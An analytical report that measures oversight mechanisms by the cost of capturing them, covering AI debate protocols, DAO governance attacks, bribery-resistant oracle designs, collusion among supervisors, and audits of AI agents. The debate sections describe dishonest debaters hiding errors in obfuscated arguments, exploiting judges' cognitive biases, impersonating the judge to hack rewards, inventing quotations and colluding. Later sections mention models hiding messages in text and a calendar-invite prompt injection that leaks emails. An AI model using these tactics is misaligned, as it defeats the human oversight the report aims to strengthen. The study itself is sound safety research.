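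Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use a large number that is the product of two unknown primes to illustrate the problem. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is, divides the possible factors into intervals, and says that no interval contains an actual factor. The challenger can refute this only by finding a factor, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for doing that on an ordinary computer. Dividing the range into intervals takes almost no computation, so the dishonest debater needs far less computation than the challenger.

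In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which removes this advantage. The first debater must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The challenger can stop the debate at any step, and the judge then rules on that step alone. An honest debater can win using only polynomial computing time, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more.

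Human judgments are uncertain, so the first debater states a probability for each step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the conditions under which this works. The conclusion must not be too sensitive to individual judgments. If changing the probabilities of those judgments by one percentage point can change the probability of the conclusion by at most K points, the number of samples the judge needs to settle a disputed step grows with K². Even when K is 1, the constants in the proof require tens of millions of samples of human judgment. A practical version could probably use far fewer.

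Writing out the whole argument may be a bigger obstacle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can judge may be impossibly long even when the AI system's own version is short. The debaters could shorten it by expanding only the parts they dispute, but then a dishonest debater can hide an error again.

Prover-estimator debate is designed to avoid both problems. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses a part and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that part. The final round compares the estimate with a human judgment. The prover's reward increases with the size of the estimate's error, but only if the prover named the direction of the error correctly.

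Suppose a claim has ten parts, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides an error the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by about one point. The prover gains very little from the lie, even though nobody has found the false part.

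Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can do this with computing effort "comparable" to the prover's. In the proof, however, the estimator's effort is a multiple of the prover's that grows with:

q × 2^(3q)

Here q is the number of parts in each split. The expression equals 128 for two parts, about 164,000 for five and more than 10 billion for ten. Longer debates and stricter limits on error increase the multiple further. The multiple is an upper limit, and a trained estimator might need much less. But the proof gives little practical reassurance about arguments that divide into many parts at once.

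The honest prover must also be able to answer every part correctly, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Each percentage point of doubt about the individual studies adds at most four points of doubt about whether most studies support the drug. An argument that needs all of 100 steps to be right is much less stable, because a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to undermine the conclusion. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

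If an honest prover has no stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. This helps a competitor who wants the judge to refuse a safe model, but not a developer who wants approval for a dangerous one.

| Design | What it costs to refute a lie | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Possibly more computing than anyone has | The challenger can find any error |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Polynomial computing time, however much the liar uses | The full argument is short enough to write out and not too sensitive to single judgments |
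| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | A limited but possibly very large multiple of the liar's computing | An honest prover can answer every part and has a stable argument |

### How accurate the judges are

All these results assume that the judge usually gets the last, narrow question right. Early experiments with language models let debaters see something the judge couldn't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges did better than AI judges in every format.

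Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes these and earlier experiments, and reports that judges were more accurate with two debaters than with one adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge.

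In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, one true and one false. About half the human judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows how often judges chose the true statement. The AI judges in the table had no instructions to hold a particular belief.

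| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that most of the AI judges had little room to improve because the models already contained the facts. People improved, but they still chose the false statement 42% of the time. A single adviser didn't help them.

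A critic seems to help only if it is better than the judge at spotting errors. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge approved by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often the judge rejected right ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge did less of its own checking once it had a critique. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so the opponent need not contribute much.

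Style alone can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to identify the culprit in debates about detective stories. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit biases, such as by adding jargon, fallacies or length. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the rewritten side, whether that side was right or wrong. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single technique.

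The way they prepared the speeches also shows how little effort an attack could take. They tested each version on six AI models and generated a new one unless it persuaded at least one model and turned none against it. An attacker could search for misleading arguments in the same way without any contact with the real judge. An honest debater could use the same techniques, but then the verdict might depend on which side had tried more versions.

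Training a debater on a judge's verdicts can amount to a much longer search for ways to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to include comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its answers did this by 30% of the way through training. Its rewards rose even though its accuracy fell.

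The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with an opponent that was rewarded for defeating it, and at 72.6% without one. With the opponent, accuracy then held up through much more training. Rewarding the model directly for correct answers, which is impossible when nobody knows them, gave 77.3%. This is good evidence that an opponent can make it harder to win approval for a wrong answer.

But the opponent also learned to mislead the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had to impose limits of up to 150 words, and they think debaters will learn to exploit current judges unless designers restrict the debaters. When they weakened the judge, the opponent often invented quotations, though letting the first debater reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. The opponent improved only slowly when they rewarded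 it for convincing the judge of the truth. Irving and colleagues' central claim therefore doesn't hold for every judge. An opponent can make a false approval harder to obtain while making a false refusal easier.

### Colluding debaters and shared blind spots

An opponent can't add more to C than it costs to silence it. An attacker will choose the cheaper of two methods:

C = the lower of (cost of misleading the judge despite the opponent) and (cost of silencing the opponent + cost of misleading the judge alone)

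Suppose an attacker must spend $500,000 on computing to find a case for a false claim that persuades the judge despite an honest opponent, but only $5,000 to find one that persuades the judge when the opponent argues badly. If the opponent's operator would accept a $50,000 bribe to make it argue badly, the cost of capture, C, is $55,000. If the attacker runs both debaters, no bribe is needed and C is $5,000.

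Irving and colleagues discourage collusion by making debate zero-sum, so neither debater can gain by helping the other. They warn that if a designer rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, they could agree on consistent lies. An outside payment large enough for both to share would have the same effect. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists collusion between debaters as a clear way debate can fail.

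Some recent work nevertheless favours cooperation between debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds that training debaters as opponents can work less well than training them to cooperate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) finds that dishonest debaters used fake evidence and an overconfident tone, and proposes giving debaters the shared goal of informing the judge. Cooperation may improve accuracy when nobody is trying to capture the judge, but a cooperative opponent offers little protection against an attacker unless it is independent of that attacker.

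Debaters can also fail together without colluding. Irving and colleagues suggest running both debaters on the same model so that neither is stronger, but then the two are likely to miss the same errors. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of false cases when nobody points out the error and 10% when the opponent does. If the opponent misses 5% of errors, the judge accepts:

(0.05 × 60%) + (0.95 × 10%) = 12.5%

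An attacker who knows which errors the opponent misses can use only those errors and succeed 60% of the time. Using models from different companies would help only a little, because their errors overlap too.

Holland and colleagues point out that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can choose true arguments that also influence the judge's later decisions.

### Why the ratio falls as decisions grow more valuable

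If the judge's error rate is fixed, an attacker who can keep trying pays, on average, the cost of one attempt divided by that rate to succeed. The lowest error rate that Carro and colleagues measured after a debate was about 4%. At that rate, if each attempt costs $1,000, the cost of capture (C) is $25,000, regardless of how much the decision is worth.

| Value to the attacker | Capture ratio |
|---|---|
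| $10,000 | 2.5 |
| $1 million | 0.025 |
| $100 million | 0.00025 |

A judge accurate enough for small decisions is therefore highly vulnerable to attack when it rules on large ones. To keep the ratio at 1 for a $100 million decision, the judge could err in only one of 100,000 attempts, and a test on a few hundred debates could not confirm such a low rate. Limiting the attacker to one attempt doesn't solve the problem, because a 4% chance of gaining $100 million is worth $4 million and costs only $1,000. In Freysa, a 2024 game, players paid a fee for each message they sent to an AI system. The fee had reached about $450 when one player persuaded the system to release a prize of about $47,000.

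The error rate may also rise with the stakes, because an attacker with more to gain has reason to search longer for a convincing false case. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. That is a better basis for estimating C than the average accuracy Carro and colleagues measured. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) offers another useful measure, which compares how well a mechanism rewards truthful and deceptive agents. More capable systems may also be harder to judge. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments by Engels and others in which debate did better than three other oversight games, but all four worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

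Acting only on confident verdicts helps somewhat. In a pooled sample of Carro and colleagues' human judges, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those in which the judge reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100. But only 28% of verdicts met that threshold, and an attacker would also try to make the judge confident.

A safer approach is to use debate where individual mistakes do little damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant trained through debate won't sabotage its work. One of the argument's four main claims is that the setting can tolerate some errors. For example, a company can repeat a suspicious experiment, but it can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. Even a few errors during training may matter, since *Towards a Theory of Learnability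 via Debate* finds that slightly unreliable feedback from the judge can cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy.

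## Designs that raise the cost or reduce the value

A mechanism that is cheap to capture can still be safe if one captured decision gains an attacker very little. Designers can therefore reduce the value controlled, V, as well as raise the cost of capture, C. Slashing, secret ballots, random selection and median scoring all raise C. Several of the remedies below also give the attacker a new target.

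| Remedy | Effect on the ratio | Designs that can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what one decision can do | Lower V | All four, unless the decision is irreversible |
| Delays | Lower V if people can leave or object in time | All four, unless the decision is urgent |
| Vetoes | Raise C for approvals but can lower it for refusals | All four |
| Rewards for exposing false results | Raise C | Any design with a trustworthy body to settle disputes |
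| Pay that outbids bribes | Raises C | Reviewer panels and human debate judges |
| Insurance | Reduces the harm and can limit the attacker's gain | Stake voting, if misconduct leaves proof |
| Sampled audits | Raise C | AI agents and AI judges that make many small decisions |

### Limits and delays

Suppose a DAO holds $50 million and an attacker can capture its vote for $5 million, a ratio of 0.1. The DAO then limits spending by vote to $1 million a month. If the attacker has a 50% chance of keeping control from each month to the next, the expected takings are $1 million ÷ (1 − 0.5), or $2 million, and the ratio rises to 2.5. The limit also slows honest spending, since a $10 million project would take ten months to fund. It fails if the attacker can use the first captured vote to abolish it, so changing the limit has to be harder than spending money.

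An AI panel can limit how much is at stake in each decision by approving a release in stages. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends this for groups of AI agents, starting with simulations and moving on to small pilots. In the earlier example, the panel cost $50 million to capture and an early release carried an expected harm of $1 billion. If the first stage reached 1% of users and carried 1% of the harm, the ratio of capture cost to expected harm for that decision would be 5 instead of 0.05. Harm may not shrink in proportion, though, because a single user could be enough to cause a disaster. An attacker who still controlled the panel would also approve the next stage, so a different body should decide whether to continue.

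A delay between a decision and its effect gives people time to protect themselves. If an attacker passes a proposal to seize $100 million of users' deposits, and users withdraw 80% before it takes effect, V falls to $20 million. Pahari and colleagues studied the rules of 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. Of the 24 that vote on the blockchain, nine had no delay after a vote, and the rest had delays of one to three days.

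Some DAOs also delay the start of voting. The delay adds little to C, since holding $100 million of tokens for an extra week costs about $96,000 in interest, but it gives members time to organise.

Other rules deal with last-minute votes, like those that decided the Compound attack. Three of the DAOs (Angle, Origin and Frax) extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches the minimum number of votes late. A fourth, Lido, accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day. Pahari and colleagues think either rule would probably have defeated the attack on Compound. But under Lido's rule, someone who wants to block a good proposal can wait to vote until its supporters can no longer respond.

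Delay is harmful when a decision is urgent, such as one to repair software that a thief is already exploiting. An emergency exception avoids the delay but creates another way in, and Beanstalk's attacker used one. If releasing a model a quarter earlier is worth $20 million to an AI developer, a two-week wait between approval and release costs the developer about $3 million.

### Vetoes

The best evidence for vetoes comes from ten attacks in which somebody acquired tokens to take over a DAO. Pahari and colleagues took these attacks from the 28 incidents that the ETH Zurich researchers had compiled. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. The other five succeeded, including the attack on Yuan Finance, whose veto holder did nothing.

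That is a strong pattern, but ten cases can't show how much of it is due to the veto. A DAO that appoints a veto holder may also have members who watch proposals more closely. The count also leaves out people who decided not to attack because they saw a veto. Of the 48 DAOs, 15 had nobody who could stop a malicious proposal. Seven of these, including Uniswap, also gave buyers immediate voting power and had no defence against last-minute votes.

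A veto means that an attacker who wants an approval has two bodies to deal with, while one who wants a refusal can choose between them:

C for an approval = cost of capturing the vote + cost of silencing the veto holder

C for a refusal = the lower of (cost of capturing the vote) and (cost of capturing the veto holder)

If capturing the vote costs $5 million and the veto holder would accept $2 million, buying an approval costs $7 million and buying a refusal costs $2 million. For a competitor who would gain $3 million from a refusal, the veto lowers the ratio of cost to gain from 1.67 to 0.67. The veto therefore gives its holder control of part of the value, and the test has to be run again on that person. The veto holder can't spend the treasury, so stealing it still requires the vote. But the veto holder can easily sell their silence, because nobody can tell whether they were bribed or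 inattentive.

A group that holds the veto faces the same trade-off in its voting rule as Arbitrum's Security Council. The fewer votes a veto takes, the harder it is to prevent one, but the easier it is for a rival to block a good proposal. SuperRare, a DAO for digital art, elects the people who carry out its votes and checks their identities so that it could prosecute them, which adds an expected penalty to C.

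SuperRare and another DAO, CoW Protocol, also let anyone certify a vote's result by putting up money, and a challenger can dispute it by doing the same. UMA's token holders settle the dispute. This makes the DAOs less dependent on their own officials, but an attacker may now profit from capturing UMA, where a few wallets hold much of the voting power.

### Rewards for exposing a false result

A participant who can earn more by exposing a bribe than by taking it is expensive to corrupt. *Chainlink 2.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to Chainlink, which supplies blockchains with outside facts, such as prices, through groups of computers called nodes. In the proposed design, each node puts up a deposit and reports an answer, and the majority answer stands unless a node raises an alert. An alert sends the question to a second tier, a slower and more expensive body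 with the final say. If the second tier finds that the majority was wrong, the node that raised the alert receives all the deposits of the nodes that gave the false answer.

The nodes get the chance to raise an alert one at a time, in a random order that everyone can see. The first to do so takes the whole reward. With nine nodes and deposits of $50,000, a briber needs at least five false answers, so five deposits are at stake:

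reward for an alert = 5 × $50,000 = $250,000

The briber has to offer the first node more than $250,000 to stay silent. The second node then has the same opportunity, and so does every node after it:

C = 9 × $250,000 = $2.25 million

For n nodes with deposits of d each, where n is odd, the calculation is:

C = n × d × (n + 1) / 2

Bribing a large network costs roughly d × n² / 2, where d is the deposit per node and n is the number of nodes, so doubling the number of nodes doubles the total deposits but makes bribery about four times as expensive. Breidenbach and colleagues give the example of 100 nodes that each deposit $20,000, or $2 million in all, and could withstand a briber with $100 million. The formula slightly overstates the cost, because it counts the full reward even for a node that gave the false answer, and part of that node's reward would be its own deposit.

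The reward works because a lone dissenter can gain from it. In Dal Bó's committee, buying more votes than necessary made the bribe cheaper, but here every additional false answer adds another deposit to the reward for exposing the bribe. Breidenbach and colleagues give the whole reward to one node because nodes that expected to share it would accept much smaller bribes.

They presented the design as a sketch, with a formal proof still to come, and it relies on the assumption that the second tier always gives the right answer. They suggest filling the second tier with long-serving nodes that have good records and future income to lose. That makes corruption expensive but not impossible. Suppose it has five members who decide by majority, and each would sell a vote for $500,000. An attacker could then buy the second tier for $1.5 million:

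| Nodes in the first tier | Total deposits | Cost of silencing every node | Cost of buying the second tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $450,000 | $2.25 million | $1.5 million |
| 21 | $1.05 million | $11.55 million | $1.5 million |
| 101 | $5.05 million | $257.55 million | $1.5 million |

An attacker who owns the second tier doesn't need to silence anyone. If an honest node raised an alert, the second tier would confirm the false answer, and the node would lose a separate deposit meant to discourage false alarms. First-tier nodes would risk nothing by lying, so the attacker could bribe them with tiny sums. C is therefore about $1.5 million in every row, and the quadratic growth doesn't matter once silencing the nodes costs more than buying the second tier.

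The formula also assumes that a different person controls each node. If three companies ran the nine nodes, the attacker might need only three bribes of $250,000 each.

Human panels could similarly use fines to reward reviewers who expose bribed colleagues. As with the Gujarat audits, this would work best when others can reproduce the results. In a debate, the judge is the second tier, so a larger reward for the opponent can't raise C above the cost of capturing the judge.

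### Paying a supervisor to refuse a bribe

In 1986, the economist Jean Tirole studied how an employer should pay a supervisor whom a worker might bribe. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee 2009) explains his model. The worker can earn extra by pretending that a job is harder than it is. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easy, and can hide this proof but can't invent it. A supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by hiding it, so the two can share the worker's extra earnings. The employer can prevent this by paying the supervisor for the proof and by reducing what the worker stands to gain.

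The same approach would work for an inspector whom a regulator pays $200,000 for each AI system examined. Suppose one system in ten has a serious flaw, and that hiding it would be worth $1 million to the developer. On a fixed salary, with no chance of exposure, the inspector would hide it for almost nothing. If the regulator pays $1 million for proof of a flaw, the developer has to offer at least that much, and the capture ratio rises to 1. The expected cost of the reward is:

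10% × $1 million = $100,000 per inspection

The regulator could cut the basic fee to $100,000 and pay the same on average as before. But the inspector would earn $100,000 for most inspections and $1.1 million for a few, and anyone who dislikes that uncertainty would want more money. In Tirole's model, this extra payment is one of the costs of preventing collusion, though it isn't needed if the supervisor doesn't mind risk.

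The method becomes expensive when the stakes are high. If hiding the flaw were worth $10 million, the expected reward would be $1 million per inspection. Even with no basic fee, the regulator would pay $800,000 more than before. The regulator might do better to reduce the developer's gain, for instance by requiring a $500,000 repair instead of refusing approval. A $500,000 reward would then be enough, but developers would have less reason to avoid flaws. Tirole's employer faces the same problem, because workers who gain less also make less effort.

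A developer can also pay the inspector not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model. If a proper inspection costs the inspector $20,000 in time and equipment, the $1 million reward is no longer sufficient. Looking earns the inspector an average of $80,000 after costs, while not looking is worth an average of $100,000 to a developer who doesn't yet know whether there is a flaw. The two could agree on a bribe of $90,000. The reward has to rise to $1.2 million to prevent this:

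(10% × $1.2 million) − $20,000 = $100,000

If looking cost $1,000, the reward would need to rise by only $10,000. Bac and Kucuksenel likewise find that the employer can ignore this kind of bribe when supervision is cheap and likely to uncover information.

Large rewards also tempt inspectors to invent flaws, or to threaten to do so. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) finds that the possibility of collusion costs the employer nothing extra if the supervisor's report is "hard" information, meaning it rests on evidence. A recorded test in which a model helps design a weapon comes close to this standard if others can repeat it, but an inspector's opinion that a model seems untrustworthy does not.

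An earlier version of Tirole's paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), shows how badly supervision can fail without such evidence. An engineer samples the parts that a worker makes and reports how many are faulty, while the employer sees only that the parts arrive. If the engineer and the worker can secretly share money, they will always make whichever report pays them most, so the engineer is useless to the employer at any salary. The employer can recover some control by tying the engineer's pay to a later sign of quality that it can observe. A regulator could similarly hold back part of an evaluator's fee until a model has been in use for a year, though a rare disaster might not happen within that time.

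Tirole expects most hidden payments to be favours instead of cash, and argues that long relationships make favours easier to exchange. He sees this as one reason governments move civil servants from post to post. Regular rotation would therefore raise C for a panel of AI evaluators, but the panel would lose people who know a developer's systems well. Token holders are usually too numerous to reward individually with favours.

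### Insurance for those harmed

Insurance compensates the victims of an attack and can also limit how much an attacker takes. In the design by Deb and colleagues, the deposits that protect a blockchain also insure its users. Suppose deposits total $300 million and an attack would cost the attackers a third of them, or $100 million. The designers could set aside $80 million of the lost deposits for victims and have the network destroy the other $20 million.

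Users bid for this cover in an auction. An exchange that wants to pay out $10 million before a customer's transfer is beyond dispute buys $10 million of cover, and those who can't get cover wait until the transfer is safe. If everybody follows this rule, no more than $80 million is at risk at any time. The attackers would lose $100 million, so the ratio stays at or above 1.25. Growing demand raises the price of cover, and because depositors receive the payments, higher prices attract more deposits. Users have to buy cover well in advance, or an attack that rewrote the record could erase the purchase.

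Insurance can also reduce C, because attackers can buy it too. If they bought all $80 million of cover, they would recover that much of their own deposits and lose only $20 million. For this reason, Deb and colleagues would destroy part of the deposits, and that part must be larger than what an attacker could take from uninsured users.

Under Chainlink's proposal, deposits used to reward the node that raised the alert can't also compensate victims. Breidenbach and colleagues suggest that users buy separate insurance policies, which would pay out automatically when the second tier corrects the first. That would make the second tier more attractive to capture, because an attacker could buy policies, have the second tier "correct" a true answer, and collect the insurance.

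Insurance would rarely change an AI developer's incentive to capture an oversight panel, because it doesn't reduce the revenue from a wrongful approval. It is more useful where AI agents make financial decisions and the losses are easy to prove.

### Open competition and sampled audits

Vitalik Buterin has proposed replacing a single AI decision-maker with an open market of models. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*, different developers contribute models, anyone can trigger a spot check, and a human jury evaluates the model's work. Buterin is worried about attacks like the one in the article's example, where hidden instructions in a calendar invitation make ChatGPT send a user's private emails to a stranger. Such a trick is less likely to work on several different models than on one, although models often share weaknesses.

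Sampling is cheap because the jury sees only a few cases. If models make 10,000 decisions and each jury case costs $2,000, checking everything costs $20 million, while checking 5% costs $1 million. The penalty must then make up for the decisions that nobody checks. If s is the share of decisions checked, and the jury reverses every false one it sees, a dishonest developer breaks even when:

s × penalty = (1 − s) × gain from a false decision

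If the gain is $10,000 and 5% of decisions are sampled, the penalty has to be at least $190,000. Sampling 20% lowers that minimum to $40,000. Letting anyone trigger a check makes suspicious decisions more likely to reach the jury, but an attacker could flood the jury with pointless requests, so a failed challenge should cost the challenger something.

*Distilled Human Judgment*, an essay by a member of the Ethereum Foundation's staff, applies a similar idea to false information on social media. It suggests having models compete to predict which posts will receive a community note, a correction that users write and approve. Two days later, the actual notes show which models predicted best. Human reviewers could then prioritize the posts that those models flag, which might cut the time to a correction from five hours to 30 minutes. The author defines aligned AI as AI that best matches human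 spot checks. A model could meet that definition by learning to please the checkers, much as the debaters in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' experiment learned to mislead their judge.

An attacker can bribe a jury even if nobody knows its members in advance. Breidenbach and colleagues warn of "prospective" bribes, which an attacker offers to whoever gets a role later. In the earlier example of panels drawn from 500 people, bribing 20% of the pool cost $5 million. An attacker could instead promise $50,000 to anyone who was drawn and voted as asked, which would cost at most $250,000 for a five-person panel. Making that promise to 500 people without anyone reporting it would be very hard, so the main protection is the risk of exposure rather than the draw itself.

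Sampled audits suit AI agents and AI judges that make thousands of small, reversible decisions. They offer little protection when a single decision can publish a model's weights, because a later audit can't undo the release.

### Anti-collusion rules for AI agents

An attacker who has bribed several agents still needs them to keep working together, and competition authorities have long experience of breaking up such arrangements. Idowu and colleagues sort the methods used against human collusion into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and suggest a version of each for AI agents. Most of the evidence they cite on AI agents comes from simulations.

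Leniency rewards the first member of a group to confess. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for fixing prices, but one of them, MAN, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. Idowu and colleagues describe a version by Banerjee for pricing software. A regulator promises to compensate the first program to cut its price for any revenue it loses if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. In theory, each program then does best by cutting first, so prices fall at once and the regulator never has to pay. A defender can thus use the same trick as Dal Bó's briber, who also promises money for a case that never arises.

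In one simulation, Chica and colleagues penalised pricing programs that charged more than the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. Blame is much harder to assign in a real system, because agents trained on similar data may act alike without any agreement, and some language models can hide messages in ordinary text. A developer may also evade a penalty by changing 1% of a model's parameters and presenting it as a new agent. An operator's deposit or legal identity is therefore a better target for punishment than the agent's reputation.

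Designers can also make coordination harder by hiding agents' actions from one another until all have voted. A bribed agent then can't check whether the others are keeping to the deal. But agents that can't communicate also can't correct one another's honest mistakes, and overseers still need full records of what the agents did. Keppo and colleagues found less collusion when agents were more numerous and used different algorithms. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team responsible for an agent's performance should have no control over the thresholds for detecting collusion.

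Rewards for informers need a limit, because agents could take turns colluding and confessing to collect them. If two agents each lose a $10,000 deposit and the one that confesses receives $30,000 from public funds, their operators make a joint profit of $10,000 every time. Paying the reward only from confiscated deposits, as in the Chainlink design, removes that profit, because the operators could get back no more than they deposited.

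## How well the ratio predicts capture

The capture ratio predicts that outsiders will capture mechanisms whose cost of capture, C, is below the value controlled, V, and will not capture the others. But some mechanisms with very low ratios have survived for years, and attackers have captured others whose ratios looked high.

### Rich treasuries that nobody robbed

The closest thing to a test is Feichtinger and colleagues' comparison of 26 DAOs on 31 March 2024. Most of these DAOs count only delegated tokens in votes, so the market value of those tokens is a rough upper estimate of C.

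In nine of the 19 DAOs with a treasury figure, the treasury was worth more than the delegated tokens, and in one it was worth 34 times as much. But much of this wealth was in the DAOs' own tokens, whose price would probably collapse after a theft. With those tokens left out of the treasuries, only Ampleforth, a cryptocurrency project, had a treasury worth more than its delegated tokens. The last column gives the capture ratio for an attacker who takes only the treasury's other assets and loses the full value of the tokens used to win the vote.

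| DAO | Treasury as a share of delegated tokens | Without the DAO's own tokens | Capture ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampleforth | 837% | 509% | 0.2 |
| Radicle | 490% | 26% | 3.9 |
| Gitcoin | 416% | 41% | 2.4 |
| ENS | 252% | 10% | 9.8 |
| Uniswap | 187% | 0% | Nothing to take |

Ampleforth's treasury was worth more than its delegated tokens throughout the period that Feichtinger and colleagues charted. They call it an attractive target but mention no attempt to attack it.

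One reason may be that an outsider couldn't get the tokens. The two versions of Uniswap examined had only about 9% as many Ampleforth tokens for sale as holders had delegated. The market value of the votes therefore understated how hard they were to buy.

That doesn't explain why people who already had enough tokens for a capture didn't attempt one. Four addresses each held more Ampleforth tokens than all holders combined had delegated. An owner with twice the delegated amount would have risked at most 200 units of value to gain 509, a ratio of 0.39. The owners may have held back because they were exchanges or founders with businesses to protect, or because they expected other holders to delegate more tokens during the two days before voting opened, but the data don't show which.

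Existing voters could also share out a treasury among themselves. Holders of just over half the delegated tokens would risk about 50 units to take Ampleforth's treasury of 509 units, or the same amount to take Gitcoin's treasury of 41. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no case in which a majority had done this to a minority. DigixDAO had a low ratio because its treasury was worth more than all its governance tokens, and this led holders to vote to dissolve the organisation and return its Ethereum currency to every holder.

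Compound is a miss in the other direction. Its treasury, including its own tokens, was worth 1.2% of its delegated tokens, and only 22% of those tokens usually voted. Even at that turnout, the ratio for an attacker who lost every token would have been:

C / V = 22% / 1.2% = about 18

Four months later, attackers won the vote described earlier. They could hope to resell their tokens, and if their only loss was 1.7% in interest, the ratio falls to 0.3. The treasury figure may also have left out what they wanted. Either way, a designer who relied on the table would have worried about Ampleforth, not Compound.

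Two cases are too few to establish a success rate. A fair test would calculate the ratio for many DAOs on one date, follow them for several years, and compare how often those with ratios above and below 1 were attacked. It would also have to update the ratios as treasuries and token prices changed. The delegated tokens of ENS, Gitcoin and Uniswap were once worth more than those DAOs' treasuries.

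Such a test should include a rival predictor, whether anybody is watching. Feichtinger and colleagues found that smaller DAOs tended to be more at risk. Synthetify's attacker spent two months checking that nobody would respond, which suggests that neglect mattered at least as much as the price of the tokens.

### Why so little money goes into politics

Political scientists have a much older version of the same puzzle. In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why Americans spent so little on political campaigns when government decisions were worth so much. Campaign spending was then about $200 million, while public spending and the costs of regulation totaled hundreds of billions.

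The gap was still there when Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, compared industries' contributions with what they received:

| Industry | Contributions | What the government provided | Contributions divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | $13.2 million in 2000 | $134 billion in contracts | 0.0001 |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million in 2000 | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies | 0.02 |
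| Dairy | $1.3 million in 2000 | Almost $1 billion in price supports | 0.001 |
| Sugar | $192,000 in 1985 | More than $5 billion over five years | 0.00004 |

The defence figure overstates the gain, since contractors have to spend part of the money building what they sell. The sugar example is harder to dismiss. The industry's subsidy survived by 267 votes to 146, but the researcher Thomas Stratmann estimated that it would have lost by 203 to 210 without the industry's contributions.

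Companies bought less influence than we would expect if it were that cheap. Only 60% of the 500 largest American companies had a political action committee, a fund through which organisations give to candidates. The law let a committee give a candidate up to $10,000 per two-year election cycle, but the average contribution was $1,700 and only 4% of contributions were near the limit.

Ansolabehere and colleagues explain this by arguing that most contributions buy very little. They surveyed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress and found that, in three cases out of four, contributions had no statistically significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. In their own analysis of the House of Representatives from 1978 to 1994, an extra $60,000 from corporate committees moved a member's pro-business voting score by at most two points out of 100, while changing the member's party moved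 it by more than 30. When they compared each member only with that member's own record in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

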